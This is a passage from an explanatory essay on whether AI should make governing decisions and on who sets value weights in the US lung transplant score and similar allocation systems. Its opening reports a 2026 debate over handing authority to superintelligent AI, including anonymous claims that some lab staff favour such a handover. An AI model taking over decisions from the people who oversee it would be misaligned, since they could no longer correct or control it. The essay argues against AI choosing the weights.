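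Teslo, a scientist and writer, objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover to AI, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to one. She also doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Her doubt matters even on Raz's theory, because his third condition requires people to be able to tell that an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, interprets this as requiring that people be able to form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy. They may be unable to check the plans of a system far more intelligent than they are, though they can check a dosing program against blood tests.

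Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the idea in an October lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that much of the industry accepts human displacement because people think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He argued that AI has displaced people less than those who hold this view would have expected, given what it can already do. But he admitted that he could be wrong, and that if AI-run companies started to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a later essay based on the lecture, Ball states that his views are not necessarily OpenAI's.

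On 25 November, Axios published Mills's (2026) report in *Scoop* on views at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited past remarks in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

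Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports Amodei's argument that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to the old debate about autocracy: a central ruler might decide faster, but that wouldn't justify giving up self-government. Amodei said the Axios report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

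Others disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's disavowal of handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He calls Axios's framing uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI write software already lets it make some decisions. He also argues that the critics of handover lack a workable plan for keeping control of superintelligent AI. The only alternative he considers no worse is not to build it.

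The remarks Axios collected show that Amodei favours giving AI some important decisions, but not that he wants it to govern. The employees' views come from anonymous accounts, so we can't tell how common they are. The dispute also has a commercial side. Ball works for a competitor, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" to position themselves while building much the same products.

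### Does the case for self-driving cars extend to government?

Mills reports that supporters of handing more decisions to AI often point to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show automated cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, people should let an AI govern if it does so better than they do.

The argument works well for driving because people mostly agree on the goal, as they do with automatic emergency brakes. The passenger chooses the destination, anyone can compare injuries per mile, and a regulator can take a faulty fleet off the road. A government, by contrast, has to choose goals for people who want different things, and they will disagree afterwards about whether those goals were met.

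Even with cars, safety statistics don't settle everything. In an invented city, automation might change the number of deaths in a year like this:

| Where people die | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| In cars | 70 | 30 |
| On foot | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

Thirty fewer people die overall, but pedestrian deaths rise by ten. However well the automated cars drive, the city still has to decide whether to accept this or make the cars slow down near crossings, which would protect pedestrians but lengthen everyone's journey. It also has to decide separately whether to ban human driving. Some people value driving themselves, while others mainly want to be safe from human drivers.

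Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task fits the car fairly well but is harder to apply to courts and hospitals. An AI that decided every bail hearing in a state would be completing a task, but it would also be exercising one of the government's most serious powers. If the legislature had set the threshold for detention and could change it, voters would keep some control over that power. If the AI had chosen the threshold, it would be governing the people it jailed, even if its operators called the job a task.

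## Who should set the value weights, and how?

In the United States, a published formula ranks patients who need a lung transplant. Its weights determine how much a patient's risk of dying without a transplant counts relative to other factors, such as the years of life a transplant would add, whether the patient is a child, and how close the patient lives to the donor. Patients, doctors and officials have argued about those weights since 2019, and the records show who wanted which weights and who chose them.

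The law sets the aims of organ allocation but not how much each one counts. It requires the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, to rank patients by urgency, avoid futile transplants, promote access and place organs efficiently.

### How the lung score works

Until 2023, OPTN sorted patients into groups by distance, blood type and age, so a patient 249 nautical miles from the donor could come ahead of a much sicker one at 251. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, describe the score that replaced those groups:

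1. Formulas rate each patient from 0 to 100 percent on each factor.
2. The network multiplies each rating by the factor's weight. Urgency has a weight of 25, so a rating of 75.6 percent earns 18.9 points.
3. It adds up the points, and the patient with the highest total gets the first offer.

These formulas imply exchange rates between the aims. Each extra year a patient is expected to live after a transplant, up to five years, adds about 5 points. Being under 18 adds 20 points, as much as four of those years. Urgency points rise more steeply as expected survival gets shorter, because the committee that designed the score thought a day matters more to someone with few left. A patient expected to live for 30 of the next 365 days without a transplant gets 4.6 points more than one expected to live for 60, while the gap between patients expected to live for 300 and 330 days is only 0.4 points.

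### Turning comparisons into weights

UNOS, which ran the network at the time, wanted to separate clinical judgements from ethical ones, much as Denver did with its police bullets. It used the Analytic Hierarchy Process for the ethical judgements. In this method, people compare two aims at a time and rate how much more one matters than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

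A respondent might consider urgency twice as important as survival after the transplant and four times as important as closeness to the donor, and survival three times as important as closeness. Her weight for each criterion is the cube root of the product of the numbers in its row of the table, divided by the sum of the three cube roots.

| | Against urgency | Against survival | Against closeness | Cube root | Weight |
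|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Closeness | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency matters twice as much as survival, and survival three times as much as closeness, then urgency should matter six times as much as closeness, but she said four. Changing that answer to six would give weights of 60 percent for urgency, 30 percent for survival and 10 percent for closeness. An interviewer can point out the mismatch and let her decide which answer to change.

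Combining different people's answers is harder. If a second respondent thinks survival is twice as important as urgency, the usual average of the two answers is 1, or equal importance, which neither of them believes. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports this kind of split in the real exercise. Some patients and hospital staff gave extreme answers favouring urgency and others gave extreme answers favouring survival, while the averages leaned only moderately either way.

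### What people answered and what the committee chose

The exercise had 196 participants, who spent an average of eight minutes on it. Transplant hospital staff made up 44 percent and patients, including recipients and their families, 31 percent, so it was closer to a survey of people involved in transplants than of the public. Alcorn also reports the weights that the research firm RTI inferred from how the old rules had ranked patients:

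| Aim | Old rules | Participants' answers | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Helping people who are hard to match | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Past living donors | none | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Closeness to the donor | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

(The answers count six groups of participants equally. Age means priority for children, except that the old rules put adults first when the donor was an adult.)

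The committee had analysts simulate ten sets of weights instead of simply adopting the answers. With equal weight on urgency and survival, and 10 percent on closeness, the simulation predicted 260 deaths on the waiting list, compared with 435 under the old rules. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival reduced the predicted deaths to 231. The committee still chose equal weights, which produced the best combined survival before and after transplant.

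Some of its other choices are harder to defend. It gave past living donors less than half the weight that participants wanted, partly because raising it would have meant lowering other weights. But lowering all the other weights in proportion would not have changed the ranking of patients who have never donated an organ. Since donors very rarely need a lung, the extra weight would have affected hardly anyone.

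After the exercise, the committee also changed the survival measure from one year to five. Several participants had asked for a longer period, and one wrote that it would change their vote. But nobody had been asked how much weight the five-year measure should get.

OPTN's board made the final decision, and the score took effect in March 2023. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, finds that transplant rates rose and waiting-list deaths fell afterward, while short-term survival did not worsen.

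### An emergency change to the weights

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that more lungs had been going to patients out of order since the new score began. The weights have little effect if organ coordinators skip the list. On 20 November the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on closeness from 10 to 15 percent, hoping that shorter trips would make the ranking easier to follow.

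According to OPTN (2025), all members of the lung committee were uncomfortable with changing the score when out-of-order offers were already falling towards their earlier level. They voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that the change was the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Understanding Recent Lung Allocation Policy Updates* says the committee unanimously opposed the change, but the minutes don't support a claim that strong.

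Most of the argument has been about the five points, but the board also replaced the curves that convert distance into points. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) prints both versions, so anyone can work out the effect. Take two patients who differ only in urgency and distance:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 90 | 180 |
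| Distance from the donor, in nautical miles | 1,000 | 400 |
| Urgency and distance points before the change | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| Urgency and distance points after the change | 13.9 | 16.8 |

Patient A, who is in more danger, used to come first and now comes second. With the new weights but the old curves, A would still have been ahead, by 20.9 points to 16.7. The new curve is much steeper between 400 and 1,000 miles. A patient at the far end of that range used to lose as many points as three months of expected survival were worth, and now loses as many as 23 months are worth.

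Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) reports a study that modelled the change for 3,917 patients. Of those in the top ten under the old score, 23.9 percent dropped out of the top ten. Patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs from fewer donors, lost more than others. OPTN had raised their points in September 2023, after its first monitoring report (Lyden, 2025, *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*).

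The board used an emergency procedure, so it asked for public comments only afterwards. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution, argued that a change that took six months to introduce can't have been an emergency. The argument is strong because the board could have used those months to consult people and run fuller simulations.

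### The delayed kidney score

OPTN planned a similar score for kidneys and ran a public comparison exercise for it in 2022 (Larkin, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, 2022). In September 2023 the board told the kidney committee to add new goals, including fewer discarded kidneys and fewer out-of-order offers (OPTN, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024*, 2024). The committee was still working on these in early 2025. By November 2025 the project was on hold, and board members were discussing what the lung change would mean for restarting it.

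*Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that 4,595 kidneys went to patients out of order in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020. Kidneys never had the new kind of score, so something else must have caused that rise. The same cause may also explain part of the rise for lungs, which weakens the case for changing the lung weights.

### Other ways to find the weights

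In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) gave people more control than the lung exercise did. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built two models of how they would choose a recipient, one by comparing pairs of cases and the other by writing a scoring rule, and then picked the one that represented them better. For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the recipient with the highest combined score wins. Participants felt that their models reflected their beliefs, and the combined rule distributed food more fairly than staff had. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions.

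Freedman and colleagues used public answers more cautiously in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them by matching them with other patients' donors. The researchers asked people to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and general health, and used the answers to estimate a weight for each type of patient. The algorithm used these weights only to choose between sets of matches that gave the same number of transplants. The public's preferences therefore did not reduce the total number of transplants, but they did make a transplant less likely for the types of patients people favored least.

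Researchers can also infer weights from what a policy already does, as RTI did for lungs. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this for Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor families. Progresa gave priority to indigenous households, but that alone doesn't show that the government valued their welfare more, because they also benefited more from the money. After allowing for this larger benefit, the researchers found that the programme's choices implied a lower weight on indigenous households' welfare than on others'.

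Inference of this kind can reveal weights that nobody has admitted to, but it can't show that they are right. The results also depend on which cases are compared. RTI's figure of 81 percent for closeness came from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With more realistic distances, closeness still mattered most, but by a much smaller margin.

### Changing answers and outvoted minorities

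People don't always give the same answer when asked the same moral question twice. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024) asked participants who should get a kidney, repeating the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani et al., 2025) found rates of 6 to 20 percent among more than 400 people, and some participants' underlying priorities also seemed to shift. Models trained on people's earlier answers became worse at predicting their later ones.

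Some of these changes are careless mistakes, but others come from thinking harder, and an average treats both alike. Asking twice helps identify unstable answers, and discussion can help people settle on a view. According to OPTN (2020), the lung committee's members met to discuss their trade-offs before repeating their comparison exercise. The 196 outside participants had no such meeting. *WeBuildAI* let people inspect a model of their own views before using it, which is a better safeguard than eight minutes of questions. Inferring weights from past decisions avoids the problem of wording, but it preserves whatever prejudices shaped those decisions.

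Even stable answers can be unfair to a minority. If most people would rather give a kidney to a young patient than an old one, following the majority every time could leave old patients with almost no kidneys. Freedman and colleagues limit this harm by using preferences only to break ties. The lung committee set a floor for children, aiming to give them at least as much access as they had under the old rules. A floor like this protects a group even when few of its members answer the survey.

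Voting has a deeper problem. Suppose three residents rank three policies for scarce organs:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Sickest first | Most years gained | Longest wait |
| Resident 2 | Most years gained | Longest wait | Sickest first |
| Resident 3 | Longest wait | Sickest first | Most years gained |

Two of the three prefer "sickest first" to "most years gained", two prefer "most years gained" to "longest wait", and two prefer "longest wait" to "sickest first", so whichever policy is chosen, a majority would prefer a different one.

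The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no voting rule can avoid every difficulty of this kind. With three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
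- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

*WeBuildAI* gives up the third condition by using the Borda count, which gives an option no points for a last place and one more point for each place above that. Suppose three people rank a shelter first, a school second and a church third, while two rank the school first, the church second and the shelter third. The school wins by seven points to the shelter's six. If the church drops out, the shelter wins by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about the shelter or the school. In return, the Borda count often favours options that most people find acceptable. Here, the school is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five people rank the shelter last.

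The lung exercise avoids Arrow's result because it measures how strongly people prefer one aim to another, not just how they rank them. But it assumes that a "3" means the same to everyone, and it rewards exaggeration, since someone who answers 9 moves the average further than someone who answers 3. Every method involves such choices, so whoever runs an exercise should pick the rule for combining answers before seeing them.

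### Who has the best claim to choose?

Several groups could set the weights, and each has something the others lack:

| Who chooses | Claim to choose | What they know | How others can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters elect it to settle disputes about values | Broad public priorities, but few technical details | Elections, courts and later laws |
| Agency | The law gives it the task | How the system works nationally | Public comment, courts and elected officials |
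| Professional body | Its members do the work | The evidence and what usually happens to patients | Published reasons and outside review |
| People affected | They live with the results | What each outcome is like | Open selection of those who take part |
| Organisation using the system | It is responsible for the decision | Local needs and limits | Regulators, lawsuits and complaints |
| Developer | It builds the model | What each technical choice does | Contracts and audits, unless the method is secret |
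| The AI itself | It may reason more carefully | A wide range of arguments and data | People can retrain it or switch it off |

When the state uses its power over people, the legislature has the best claim to set the aims and limits. But few legislators could say whether urgency should have a weight of 25 percent or 23.6 percent, so they will usually have to leave the exact weights to an agency. The agency should have to show how its weights serve the aims in the law.

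Professionals know most about the likely effects, but they also have interests. In the lung exercise, staff of the organisations that collect organs gave efficient placement more weight than any other group did. A blog post, *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), raised concerns about taking weights from interested parties. The people affected by the decisions have interests too. A patient with blood type O has a reason to want more points for blood type, and a panel of released defendants would probably choose a different jail threshold from a panel of crime victims. Professionals and the people affected both know things that officials don't, so an agency should hear from both without letting either decide alone.

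Participation also means little if decision-makers can ignore participants' answers without giving reasons. AST, a society of transplant professionals, reports that eight patient and donor representatives have resigned from OPTN's board.

A private organisation has a stronger claim to set the weights when it mainly risks its own money, as lenders do when they decide how much default risk to accept. Its claim is weaker when other people bear the consequences, and the law then has to make it take their interests into account. Patients have the best claim over their own treatment. If a drug offers a longer life with worse side effects, the patient can decide how to weigh the two without a public vote.

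Developers should explain the options but not choose between them. Neither should an AI, because nobody elected it, it loses nothing if it is wrong, and language models already give different people's lives different weights that nobody seems to have chosen. AI can still help a great deal with the analysis. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used machine learning to map the trade-offs in the lung score, and found that raising the weight for children above 20 percent would hardly increase their transplant rate. This kept the committee from taking points from other patients for almost no benefit, and people still decided how much priority children should have.

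### Keeping the weights accountable

An agency should first publish its weights, along with the full formulas, the reasons for each weight, and any places where it departed from what people asked for. OPTN did most of this for the original lung score. The formulas matter because a reader who knew only that the weight on closeness had risen from 10 to 15 percent would have missed the steeper distance curve, which did more to move Patient A down the list.

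The agency should also test how much the results depend on the weights. OPTN built a public online tool that lets anyone change the lung weights and see how sample patients' rankings change. The dispute over weights matters less if every weighting that people seriously defend gives nearly the same ranking. But if a small change moves many patients, the agency should find out who loses before it acts. The committee had time for only limited modelling of the 2025 change, but it found that deaths on the waiting list rose when closeness got more than 15 percent of the weight.

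People also need a way to appeal. A lung patient's hospital can ask a review board to raise the patient's points if the formula misjudges the case, for example by underestimating its urgency. Nine reviewers consider each request, but they can't grant extra points for distance or change the weights. Barring them from changing the weights seems sensible, because a board that could reweigh the aims for each patient would in effect replace the public formula with its own values. But patients depend on their hospital to ask, because they can't apply themselves. Anyone who objects to the weights themselves needs a different route, such as a public comment that the agency must answer. The number of comments is a poor guide to public opinion, though. For example, the Lung Transplant Foundation says nearly 350 people opposed the 2025 change through its platform, which offers a ready-made letter.

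Finally, weights need a review date. The emergency change expires twelve months after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it following public comment, so its supporters have to make the case for keeping it. OPTN plans reports every three months on deaths and transplants by blood type, height, age and region. Even so, it may be hard to tell whether the new weights worked, because out-of-order offers were already falling before the weights took effect. In June 2026 a board member asked for public figures on those offers for each organ, which would help judge the change. According to OPTN (2026), staff were still building the system to provide them.
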